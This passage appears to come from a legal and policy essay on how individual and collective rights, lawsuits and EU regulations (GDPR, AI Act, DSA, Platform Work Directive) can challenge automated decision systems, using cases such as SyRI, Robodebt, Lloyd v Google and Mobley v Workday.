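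Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* criticizes the package more broadly for moving digital governance away from collective processes and making it more individual. This criticism fits the limits on access requests well, since they would let workers keep the right to check their own files but discourage uses of that right that help other workers.

The European Parliament should settle its position on the Omnibus in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Agence Europe reported that a compromise text in an earlier round of talks among the member states would have exempted some organisations from the duty to inform people about their data, but kept the duty in employment. So at least some governments see that workers need more protection here than customers do.

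### Test cases in The Hague and Houston

A test case can end a system even if no one is fined and no one proves that it wronged them. The Dutch government's SyRI ("system risk indication") program linked official records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and debts, and flagged people who seemed likely to commit fraud. Several civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state.

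In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people whose data it used nor the court could check how it worked. The court was also concerned about discrimination, since authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. It ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

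Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest, so the claimants could challenge the SyRI statute itself without relying on someone the system had wrongly flagged. The court relied on an individual human right, which the organisations used to limit what the state could do. It left open whether a SyRI flag was an automated decision under the GDPR.

In 2024, after the judgment, the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets public bodies and some private partners share and analyse data to fight fraud and organised crime. Opponents had nicknamed it "Super SyRI". Even when a test case removes one system, the legislature can authorise another, either with better safeguards or just with a more carefully drafted law.

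Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and used the results in dismissal decisions. The supplier, SAS, treated the method as a trade secret. A teachers' union and several of its members sued. The American constitution requires a fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let the one about fair procedure go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check the scores that could get them dismissed.

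The court record shows why individual correction can fail. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district. This would be expensive, and it might change every other teacher's score, because the program calculated each score partly by comparison with the others. A teacher with a valid complaint was therefore in effect asking for a change to the whole system.

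The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test them. The district had already let its EVAAS contract lapse, so the settlement mainly stopped it from adopting a similar system. As with Uber, the practice changed before the legal result, and the lawsuit may have been only one reason for the change.

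### Appeals that stopped nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault that any one of its victims could have exposed. The scheme took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The system would average this to A$500 a fortnight, count that amount as earnings in every fortnight on benefits, and demand money back.

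In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that such an average did not prove a debt. He and others reached the same conclusion in later cases. The department accepted each result for the individual but kept the scheme, and it did not appeal. An appeal would have taken the question to a level where decisions were public and carried more weight. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, the next person with a debt and their adviser usually did not know that others had won.

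Legal aid lawyers then looked for a case they could take to the Federal Court. In 2019 they sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, and the department dropped her debt before the court could rule, as Galanter expected a repeat player to do. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The department dropped that debt too, but it had already taken her tax refund, so she still had a claim for interest. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had been unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone.

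A class action followed, and by the time the court approved its settlement in June 2021, the government had agreed to refund about A$751 million to some 381,000 people. They also received A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The tribunal appeals failed to stop Robodebt even though the claimants won. The right to contest gave each claimant a correct decision, but it did not oblige the department to apply the reasoning to anyone else. A rule requiring the tribunal to publish its decisions, or the department to review similar cases after losing, might have ended the scheme more than two years earlier. Publishing decisions would also have made it harder for the department to settle quietly.

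### Damages for a group

People can also sue for money on behalf of everyone affected. If many people each lose a little, their combined losses can make a lawsuit worthwhile and give the company a reason to change. But courts often require proof of what happened to each person, which can remove the savings from suing together.

In *Lloyd v Google*, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued in England on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by bypassing the privacy settings in Apple's browser. Lloyd suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. He argued that the court did not need to examine each person's case because everyone had suffered the same loss of control over their data.

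The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim against Google in November 2021. Under the data protection act of the time, each person seeking compensation had to show material damage or distress, not just a breach, and a heavy internet user might have suffered more than someone Google had hardly tracked. The court accepted that Lloyd could have sought a declaration that Google had broken the law, leaving individuals to claim damages afterwards. Hardly anyone would fund such a case, because the first stage would bring in no money and the second would involve millions of small claims.

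*TransUnion v Ramirez*, decided in the United States the same year, concerned a credit agency's software. TransUnion checked customers against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers by first and last name only. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing a false alert on his credit report. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

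TransUnion had put false alerts in the files of 8,185 people. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. No business had seen the alerts about the other 6,332 during the period the case covered, and the majority held that people without a concrete harm cannot sue in federal court. Limiting damages in this way makes sense if their purpose is to compensate people, but it works badly as a way to correct software, since the program had made the same mistake about all 8,185.

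*Mobley v Workday* has got further, partly because it raises the same question for everybody. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, who could then choose to join.

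Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions. It also objected that the group could be enormous, because it said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The judge did not consider the group's size a reason to keep applicants from learning about the case. Her preliminary ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

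The case shows how automation can make group claims easier. If 1,000 recruiters reject older applicants, each may have a different reason, and a court would have to examine each recruiter's decisions separately. If one program scores all the applicants, the court can ask whether that program disadvantages older people. Suing the supplier has a similar advantage, because a single judgment could affect thousands of employers. But software can also make group claims harder by giving each person a different experience. If a chatbot gives every customer different financial advice, the customers may have little in common except that they used it.

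### The EU's directive on group claims

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has let organisations bring legal actions or complaints on behalf of many affected people. Member states decide which organisations qualify. These organisations can ask a court to order a company to stop a practice (an injunction) or to provide redress such as compensation. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself.

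A post on the law blog Transformative Private Law explains why the directive nonetheless fits algorithmic harm poorly. The most obvious problem is that it protects only consumers. It does not cover a worker with an unfair performance score, a student ranked too low by an admissions system or a benefit claimant whom software flags for suspected fraud. It also would not cover the people at the centre of most of the successful cases above, including Uber's drivers, Houston's teachers and the recipients of Robodebt notices.

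Algorithms also create groups whose members do not know they belong. Residents of a polluted town can identify each other and organise a lawsuit. Ines, the decorator, might belong to a group that a credit agency's model treats as likely to default because their income is irregular, but she cannot identify the others. The model may also move people in and out of the group from month to month. If they have to join a lawsuit to receive compensation, most will not receive it.

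The GDPR adds another obstacle. Under Article 80, people can ask a non-profit organisation to act on their behalf, as the French drivers did. Member states may also let such organisations act without being asked, and in 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer association could sue Meta on this basis. But on the blog's reading, this second option does not cover compensation, for which an organisation needs a mandate from each person. It is therefore easier for an organisation to stop a practice than to win compensation for everyone affected.

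Injunctions address structural concerns better than compensation does, because an injunction changes the system, while compensation may only add to the cost of running it. But lawsuits need funding, and commercial funders expect a share of the compensation. If no organisation can afford to sue without them, the right to seek an injunction will have little effect.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The post recommends including people automatically unless they opt out, and grouping claimants by type of harm so that a court need not assess each one separately. It also recommends that courts accept online support as evidence that an organisation speaks for a group, as a Dutch court did in 2024 when it counted "likes" on a web page in a case against Oracle and Salesforce. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation wants every member state to let organisations act without a mandate. This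 would help workers because it does not depend on consumer law.

### Investigations without a complaint

A regulator can also examine a system before anyone complains. Each year the EDPB chooses a topic for coordinated action, and participating national authorities examine it using a common method. In 2024, 32 authorities looked at how 1,185 organisations handled access requests. The topic for 2027 is recruitment.

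Recruitment is a sensible choice, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part. Many also don't know their rights. PPC Land cites research by the AP that found nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. An authority can ask an employer how many applications no human read, a number an applicant could hardly discover alone.

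The results will depend on what the authorities do with the answers. Participation is voluntary, and some authorities use a coordinated action only to collect information, while others open formal investigations. An order against one company can still protect many people. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar energy firm that had run automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. Such an order protects every future customer of the firm, including those who would have passed the check and had no reason to complain.

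### What makes claims add up

| Case | Who brought it | Legal basis | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Human rights league for 171 drivers | Prohibition on solely automated decisions | Uber stopped deactivating drivers without human involvement; appeal pending |
| SyRI | Civil rights groups and a union federation | Right to private life, applied to the statute | Ended |
| Houston | Union and several teachers | Fair procedure before dismissal | District may not dismiss teachers over scores they cannot test |
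| Robodebt, tribunal | Individuals | No proof of the person's debt | None |
| Robodebt, federal court | Legal aid lawyers, then a class action | No legal basis for the debts | Ended, with refunds |
| *Lloyd* | One person for over four million | Damages for each person | None |
| *TransUnion* | One person for 8,185 | Damages for each person | Fewer than a quarter could claim damages for false alerts |
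| *Mobley* | Job applicants aged 40 and over | Discrimination by a common program | Undecided in the 2025 ruling |

The most consistent feature of the successful cases is an organisation that can sue or complain. Unions, rights groups and legal aid lawyers could compare files, pay for years of proceedings and turn down a settlement that would help only one person. Legal aid lawyers could not stop the department from dropping Masterton's debt, but they could find another client. Such support does not guarantee success, since Lloyd lost despite having experienced lawyers and commercial funding.

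Lloyd's claim failed because the law required harm to each person. An individual claim can more easily change a whole system when the rule is a prohibition, because the claimant then only has to show what the deployer did. The AP had to establish only that the software had blocked drivers without human involvement, not that each driver was honest or deserved a better rating. Similarly, the Robodebt debts were unlawful whatever the recipients had earned, because the government had no legal basis for calculating debts from averaged income.

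The remedy must also affect the whole system. The Robodebt tribunal could cancel only the debt in front of it, while The Hague court could remove the legal basis for SyRI. A fine is less direct. A company can pay it and carry on, so it has to be large enough to make the practice unprofitable. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling on deactivated drivers. That is about seven minutes of revenue at the company's 2025 turnover, while the AP's third fine equals nearly a week of revenue.

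Penalties on this scale seem less important when the deployer is a government that obeys court rulings. SyRI, for example, ended without one. Such penalties matter most for companies that save money by excluding people.

These conditions come from a few famous disputes, and lawyers and journalists remember the ones that changed something, so they cannot show how often group claims succeed. But they suggest why the same legal right can have very different effects, depending on who may use it and what a court can order.

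The benefits office that misreads irregular earnings would be harder to challenge than Uber. A claimants' association could pool its members' files and find the pattern, but benefit claimants are not consumers, so the Representative Actions Directive would not help them. A national law with suitable safeguards might exempt the decisions from the GDPR's prohibition. The GDPR also lets each member state decide whether its regulator may fine public bodies. The association's best chance might be to challenge the law itself, as the SyRI claimants did, if it could find the money and its national courts allowed an organisation to bring such a case.

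## What do individual rights leave out, and which laws cover it?

If software takes over most of an office's decisions without wronging anybody, nobody has an individual right to invoke. Individual rights also don't cover harm to people whose data a system never used, harm that appears only in statistics, or growing dependence on a system that works well. Some European laws cover parts of this by giving rights to groups or imposing duties on organisations. Of the laws discussed here, only the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires organisations to report regularly how many decisions their software makes, and only for content moderation.

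### A benefits office that makes no mistakes

Suppose the benefits office's software, which a statute authorises, makes all 100,000 decisions a year correctly. The office honours every individual right. It tells applicants about the software and explains any decision on request. Each year 5,000 people ask for a human review, and five caseworkers examine their files thoroughly and confirm every result. People used to decide every case and now decide one in twenty.

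It is hard to find anyone with a claim. Applicants who receive benefits have lost nothing, and those who don't receive them were not entitled to them. The 95 caseworkers who left may have had a right to redundancy pay, but that compensates them for losing their jobs, not the public for losing people who could decide a case. A resident who had never applied for benefits would have to show a court what harm they had suffered.

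Yet the structural concern has fully come true. Whoever sets the software's rules now has the discretion that 100 caseworkers used to share, and five people could not take over the work if the software failed. Many lawful steps like this one could lead a society to gradual disempowerment.

Many applicants would gladly give up a caseworker's discretion for more accurate decisions, but individual rights don't require anyone to weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of discretion.

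### Harm that no single file shows

Nobody is wronged in the benefits office, but in other cases people are wronged and either have no data rights to invoke or cannot show what happened to them.

Navigation apps, for example, send drivers through residential streets to avoid traffic jams. Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, points out that the apps can do this using the drivers' destinations and anonymous congestion figures. The residents get the noise and fumes, but they cannot use data protection law to see, correct or contest anything, because the apps hold no data about them.

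Other harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose 1,000 people over 50 apply to an employer whose software selects 80 of them for an interview. Without a bias against older people, it would have selected the same 80 and 20 more. The bias kept 20 people from getting an interview, but 920 were rejected, and 900 of them would have been rejected anyway. For any one of the 920, the chance that the bias changed the outcome is about 2%. Discrimination law lets courts consider statistics, but the applicant has to obtain them first, and a right to see one's own file doesn't provide them.

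*The Data Delusion* (Tisné, 2020) likens the GDPR's focus on the injured person to a rule that a case about a whole country's carbon emissions must rest on proof of their effect on one individual.

A public office can become more dependent on a system even while everybody gets correct decisions. Suppose the benefits office pays its supplier €2 million a year, and the supplier asks for €4 million a year when the contract ends. Hiring 95 caseworkers instead, at €60,000 each, would cost €5.7 million a year, and training them would take a year or two, so the office agrees to the higher price. The supplier has gained power over the office, but no applicant has a wrong decision to contest.

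Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for outside computer services that support critical functions. But a bank can meet this requirement by planning to switch to another software supplier, so it doesn't have to keep anyone who can decide a loan without software.

### Who can challenge a system that holds no data about them?

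Other areas of law might fill some of these gaps. Connected by Data, a campaign that Tennison founded, commissioned the law firm AWO to check this for three imaginary British systems, none of which uses personal data about the people it affects.

In the first scenario, London's Metropolitan Police uses anonymous records of past crimes and arrests to decide where to send patrols. This increases stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority populations. The police must have "due regard" to equality, but they can lawfully keep using the system once they have considered its effects. Residents and community groups may ask a court to review the system. They must apply within three months of its introduction or of a specific decision, and they need at least £20,000 to £30,000. They would get no compensation if they won. They may also never hear of the system, because the police can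 refuse freedom of information requests about patrols.

In the second scenario, a train company's algorithm raises fares at busy times. Passengers are much better protected than the residents in the first. A company that dominates its market may not charge excessive prices, and one passenger can sue on behalf of everyone who doesn't opt out. The potential damages are large enough that commercial funders often pay for such cases. The main difficulty is noticing the overcharge, since a passenger who sees a different fare every day can't tell what the normal fare is.

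In the third, a social media company's software blocks too many lawful posts, especially about LGBTQ+ subjects or in languages other than English. People who wrote the posts can appeal, but people who would have read them have no decision to appeal. The UK's Online Safety Act partly addresses this. It requires large platforms to publish assessments of their effect on free expression, and it lets eligible organisations bring a "super-complaint" to the regulator, Ofcom.

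The train passengers are better off because the law lets one person sue for all of them and makes the case worth funding, which has nothing to do with data. A similar procedure could cover police patrols, although a court would find it harder to put a price on an unnecessary search than on an excessive fare. None of these laws would help with the benefits office that makes no mistakes, because they all require a recognised wrong, such as discrimination or an excessive price.

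### Do rights crowd out reform?

In *Privacy's Rights Trap*, Waldman (2022) argues that individual rights can make matters worse. They make individuals responsible for regulating companies, which most people are in no position to do, and let the companies define what the rights mean in practice. They also lead people to see privacy as their own responsibility. Waldman's most serious charge is that rights crowd out needed structural reforms.

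The low rates of use support the point about responsibility. Companies affect how rights work in practice, as Uber did when it made it harder for drivers to access their data.

The evidence for crowding out is mixed. In 2026 Colorado kept a set of weaker individual rights and dropped most of its system duties, as Waldman would predict. But Hesse added strong individual rights in 1978 without giving up its duty to monitor the balance of power, and the GDPR combines individual rights with duties on organisations. Showing that rights crowd out reform would require finding legislators who would have passed something stronger if individual rights had not been an option. In Colorado, the most likely alternative to the 2026 act may have been another postponement.

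*The Limitations of Privacy Rights* makes the milder criticism that privacy law relies on rights more heavily than they can support. For each common right, it proposes a broader structural measure that would pursue the same aim more systematically. A legislature could adopt these measures and still keep the rights for people who want to use them.

### When somebody else provides the data

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) explains why giving people more control over their own data may not protect others. In one example, a former gang member called Adam posts a photograph of his tattoo on a social network for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company that sells tattoo recognition to the police buys the network, and the police use the company's software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

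Adam shared the picture willingly and approves of how the police use it, so a stronger right to refuse or to delete his data would not help Ben. Even if Adam changed his mind, somebody else with the tattoo could supply the picture. Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company vertical and his relation to everyone with the same tattoo horizontal. Data protection law deals mainly with vertical relations, but companies collect data largely to draw conclusions about people who resemble each other.

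Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which data organisations collect and for what purposes, because only such institutions can weigh the interests of everyone concerned. These institutions might forbid some data collection and require some, for instance to plan water supply or health care. She would keep some individual rights, including rights over unique biometric identifiers and a right not to be singled out from data about a whole population.

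Her argument is convincing about Adam but understates Ben's rights. Once the police compare Ben's tattoo with the database, they are using data about him, which in Europe would give him rights of his own. Tennison argues more generally that data about others limits people's control but does not take away their rights as data subjects. Still, Ben can use his rights only after the software has picked him out, and even if he wins, the police can keep using the software on other people with the tattoo.

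Democratic control could also fail Ben. Most voters don't have his tattoo and might be happy for the police to use the software. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin has warned that collective data rights could create "unjust collectives" that put the majority's interests first. Tennison replies that campaigners want such rights so that minorities can defend themselves, and says that the law would have to guarantee them a voice. This requirement is sensible, but it brings back something close to an individual or minority right as a limit on collective decisions.

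Viljoen's main standard is equality, which is different from human control. The flawless benefits office might treat all applicants equally, use data in ways a parliament had approved, and still have software decide 19 cases out of 20. Someone who objects to that needs a further argument for why people should make the decisions.

### Procedures built for one claimant

Even a good collective claim needs a court or authority that will hear it. Hakkarainen (2021) argues in *Naming something collective does not make it so* that legal procedures assume a rational individual who knows about the injury and can bring a case. Algorithms sort people into groups that change constantly and may not match any category in discrimination law, such as sex or ethnicity. People in such a group may not know it exists, and a court may not recognise it.

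Two of Hakkarainen's examples suggest that existing procedures are sometimes adequate. In one, a labour court in Bologna found in December 2020 that Deliveroo's algorithm discriminated between food couriers. The algorithm gave the best shifts to the couriers it ranked highest for reliability and participation, and made no allowance for why couriers missed work. Someone who was ill or on strike could lose future shifts just like someone who simply didn't turn up. Trade unions brought the case, so they did not have to wait for an individual courier to prove a loss.

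In Finland, a lender's credit-scoring system refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man because of a combination of factors, including his age, gender and place of residence. The national discrimination tribunal found this unlawful and prohibited the lender from using the method, which protected other applicants too.

Both decisions relied on forms of discrimination that the law already recognised, so a group such as "people with irregular earnings who recently changed phone contracts" would fare worse. Hakkarainen therefore wants public authorities to examine systems before they cause harm, with help from affected communities, so that individuals do not have to detect the problem themselves. She argues that impact assessments alone would be too weak because they rely on companies to foresee the harm and interpret the law correctly. She concedes that the procedure cannot be wholly collective,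 because the person who needs justice would then be overlooked.

### Why keep individual rights?

In *Binary Governance*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2019) argues for combining individual rights with duties on organisations. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating automated decisions: dignitary concerns about respect for a person's autonomy, justificatory concerns about whether the system's reasoning is legitimate, and instrumental concerns about consequences such as error and bias. She concludes that only individual rights can fully address the first two. An audit, for example, may find a bias, but it doesn't give Ines, the decorator, a hearing. Instrumental concerns, she argues, need oversight of the whole system.

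Individual claims can also strengthen that oversight. Kaminski (2024) argues in *Data Protection* that they bring in courts when regulators become too close to the companies they supervise. In the EU, a claim can reach the Court of Justice, which has treated data protection as a human right and interpreted it broadly. In the SCHUFA case, for example, one woman's complaint led to a ruling that also protects people who have never complained.

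Kaminski thinks the AI Act is weaker in this respect because it gives people no right to sue over a breach and leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies. Waldman and Kaminski disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both think individual rights are insufficient. They differ over whether a system without those rights would work better.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to oversight of the systems. They model it on due process, the American guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes something away, and adapt it to private companies that make many decisions quickly. One existing scheme they examine lets Americans dispute errors on their credit card bills. The card company must investigate within a fixed time and may not try to collect the disputed amount until it finishes.

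That last rule makes the right much stronger, because the card company loses money while a dispute is open and so has a reason to investigate promptly. An applicant who contests a refused benefit usually has to live without the money in the meantime, and the office loses no money by delaying. A legislature could reverse this by making the office pay until the dispute is decided, though the office would then have to recover money from people who lost.

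Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, go further and call for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. They find that recent American and European laws increasingly involve affected groups in decisions about data and AI. If the couriers in Bologna had lacked a union, a group right could have helped them.

These arguments show why individual rights are worth keeping, but they don't quite address the problem with the flawless benefits office. Its decisions are accurate, it gives everyone reasons and a hearing, and its rules come from a statute. It can satisfy all three of Kaminski's concerns while the public loses the ability to run the service without software.

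### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, combines individual and collective rights more fully than the GDPR. A platform must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, and the main factors in those decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have a person review them. If a decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

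The collective parts address several weaknesses of human review. At least every two years, the platform must involve the workers' representatives in evaluating how its systems' decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it if necessary. It must have enough staff to oversee its systems, and it may not punish those staff for overriding a decision. Representatives can call in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

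The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whether or not the worker objects. Apps can still set pay and distribute jobs automatically. They may make these decisions about a courier's work every few minutes, while a decision about the courier's account may come up only once in several years.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so its effects are still unknown. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive alone against a private company. A related Spanish rule, in place since 2021, requires all employers, not just platforms, to tell their works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This gives a council something to negotiate about but doesn't by itself give it a veto.

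### German works councils

Elected works councils in Germany have much stronger powers over some technology. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and courts have long applied this to ordinary office software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. Since 2021 employers have also had to inform the council when they plan to use AI in working procedures, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it at the employer's expense.

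In practice this has produced many agreements about what a system may record and how managers may use the results, but it has done less to settle whether software should take over the work. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not block a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The council's power depended on surveillance, so it had no say over whether employees used software to do part of their thinking.

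A company that wants to replace a large part of its staff must consult the council. The council can insist on a social plan, which usually provides severance pay, but it cannot stop the change. In 2025 TikTok planned to replace its content moderators in Berlin, about 150 people, with AI and outside contractors. The moderators went on strike, and their union demanded better severance pay and longer notice. These demands were reasonable, but meeting them would not have kept people in Berlin deciding what TikTok's users may see.

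Another limit is that fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. The benefits office would have a staff council, the public-service equivalent, with similar powers over monitoring. It could negotiate over whether the software records each caseworker's speed. If the office then cut its caseworkers from 100 to five, the council could obtain fair terms for the 95 who left, but afterwards it would represent only the five who stayed.

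### Assessing the impact beforehand

Article 27 of the AI Act, the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, does not depend on employees or applicants taking action. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system for one of these purposes, the organisation must describe:

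- how and how often it will use the system, and for how long
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The assessment must cover groups as well as individuals, so it could expose a problem such as the bias against older applicants. It can also support individual rights, because an organisation that has already written down how its system works will find it easier to explain a decision to Ines. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, which examines a similar duty in data protection law, treats assessments as a link between individual rights and the oversight of whole systems.

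Article 27 applies only from December 2027, so it has not produced anything yet. Its design has some obvious weaknesses. The organisation assesses itself and doesn't need the authority's approval. The Act encourages but doesn't require it to consult affected groups. Public authorities will have to put a summary of their assessments in an EU database, but a bank can keep its assessment from the public.

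For the flawless benefits office, the most relevant part of the assessment would be the description of human oversight, which would have to explain how the office's five caseworkers supervise the software. The office could truthfully say that they review every contested case without mentioning the colleagues who are no longer there. Because the assessment covers one system at a time, it also would not show that the tax, housing and benefits offices had all automated within a few years. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover wider risks, but these are dangers from the models, such as serious accidents, and not the share of decisions that people make.

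### Appeals and public data under the Digital Services Act

The DSA goes furthest in connecting individual appeals to oversight of the whole system. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user has six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Legal Pathways for Platform Accountability in Europe*, users can also go to court and claim compensation, and several civil society organisations have complained to regulators about how platforms handle reports and complaints.

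The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since 2024, and that the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

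As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, these figures don't measure how many decisions are wrong overall. But they show that low use is not inevitable. Users can contest the removal of a post in a few clicks and without a lawyer, and the platform already has the post. A benefits office could make complaining nearly as easy, although it would need much more time to review each complaint.

Platforms also send their reasons, without personal data, to a public database that contains billions of entries. Researchers can use it to find patterns that no user could see from one decision, such as a platform suddenly removing far more posts automatically. This would help with the third British scenario, because an organisation could investigate removals that readers never knew about.

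Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year how their services affect fundamental rights, elections and public debate. They have to reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, without any user having to prove a loss. One reason was that X had not given researchers proper access to public data.

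The DSA even provides some figures useful to people worried about human control. Each entry in the database records whether the platform made the decision fully, partly or not at all by automated means. The largest platforms must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. When TikTok replaces moderators with software, outsiders can therefore roughly track the change from one report to the next.

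The numbers have two important gaps. Platforms decide for themselves what counts as "partly" automated, so a choice that software made and a moderator confirmed in five seconds may look like a human decision. The database also covers only restrictions, so platforms don't have to submit an entry each time an algorithm recommends something. Recommendation algorithms choose what hundreds of millions of people see, which is probably a greater power than removing posts, and humans never made those choices one by one. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest ones must offer a version that doesn't use profiling.

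### What environmental law could add

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which faced a similar problem. A factory's smoke may harm each neighbour only slightly while damaging a whole region over decades. The law therefore stopped relying only on neighbours who could prove an injury. She suggests three kinds of measure for AI.

The first is public oversight, including impact assessments that an authority publishes for public comment before it adopts a system. Smuha wants these to cover democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The second is an independent body that gathers information on AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. This body would need ways to measure those effects, and the rule of law is harder to measure than soot in the air. Smuha points to existing indices that divide the rule of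 law into more concrete parts and score countries on each.

Her third proposal is a set of rights that people can use without showing that they have been harmed. Anyone could ask for information about a public authority's AI systems, comment on plans to introduce one, and go to court if the authority ignored the rules. The model is the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information and justice. The convention is slightly narrower because it lets states limit some challenges to those with a "sufficient interest" or an impaired right, though recognised environmental organisations qualify automatically. A similar rule for AI would let a claimants' association sue without first finding an applicant who was wrongly refused.

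The final AI Act does a little to address this by letting any person or organisation complain to an authority about a suspected breach, whether or not it affected them. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and the flawless benefits office hasn't committed one.

A right to take part in the decision to automate would apply to that office. Before buying the software, the office would have to publish its plans, including the loss of 95 caseworkers, and respond to comments from staff, applicants and other residents. A court could send the plans back if the office had ignored this procedure. The court could not rule that the office should keep its caseworkers, and perhaps it shouldn't be able to, since elected politicians are better placed to weigh accuracy and cost against human discretion.

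Participation can also delay useful projects. Opponents have used environmental reviews to hold up wind farms and housing, and they could do the same to a useful benefits system. If the system would speed up decisions, each extra month of consultation would keep applicants waiting longer. A sensible law might require the full procedure only when an office plans to automate a large share of its decisions.

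### Does anyone count who decides?

| Measure | Who can act | What it reveals about who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Workers, their representatives, authorities | Which decisions automated systems make or support |
| German works councils | The council | Planned uses of AI and large staff cuts, mostly inside the company |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer, then the authority | How people are supposed to oversee one system |
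| Digital Services Act | Users, organisations, researchers, regulators | How far platforms automated each restriction, and how many moderators the largest employ |
| Smuha's proposals | Anyone | Whatever the assessments and the monitoring body measure |

Unlike the Hessian act of 1970, none of the laws in the table requires an authority to monitor whether decision-making power is shifting. The DSA comes closest because its figures are published regularly, so people can see a trend. Public offices could follow a similar rule at little expense. Each year the benefits office could publish how many cases people decided alone, how many they decided with a software recommendation, and how many the software decided alone. It could also report how many of its employees were able to decide a case unaided.

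Tisné describes a French law that lets people find out how much an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them. This law provides part of what a count covering everybody would need, because an office that has to establish the algorithm's contribution for anyone who asks could also add up the answers.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a human decision, since a caseworker's signature is weak evidence of one. Inspectors could check a sample of files to see whether the caseworker had reached a view before seeing the software's answer.
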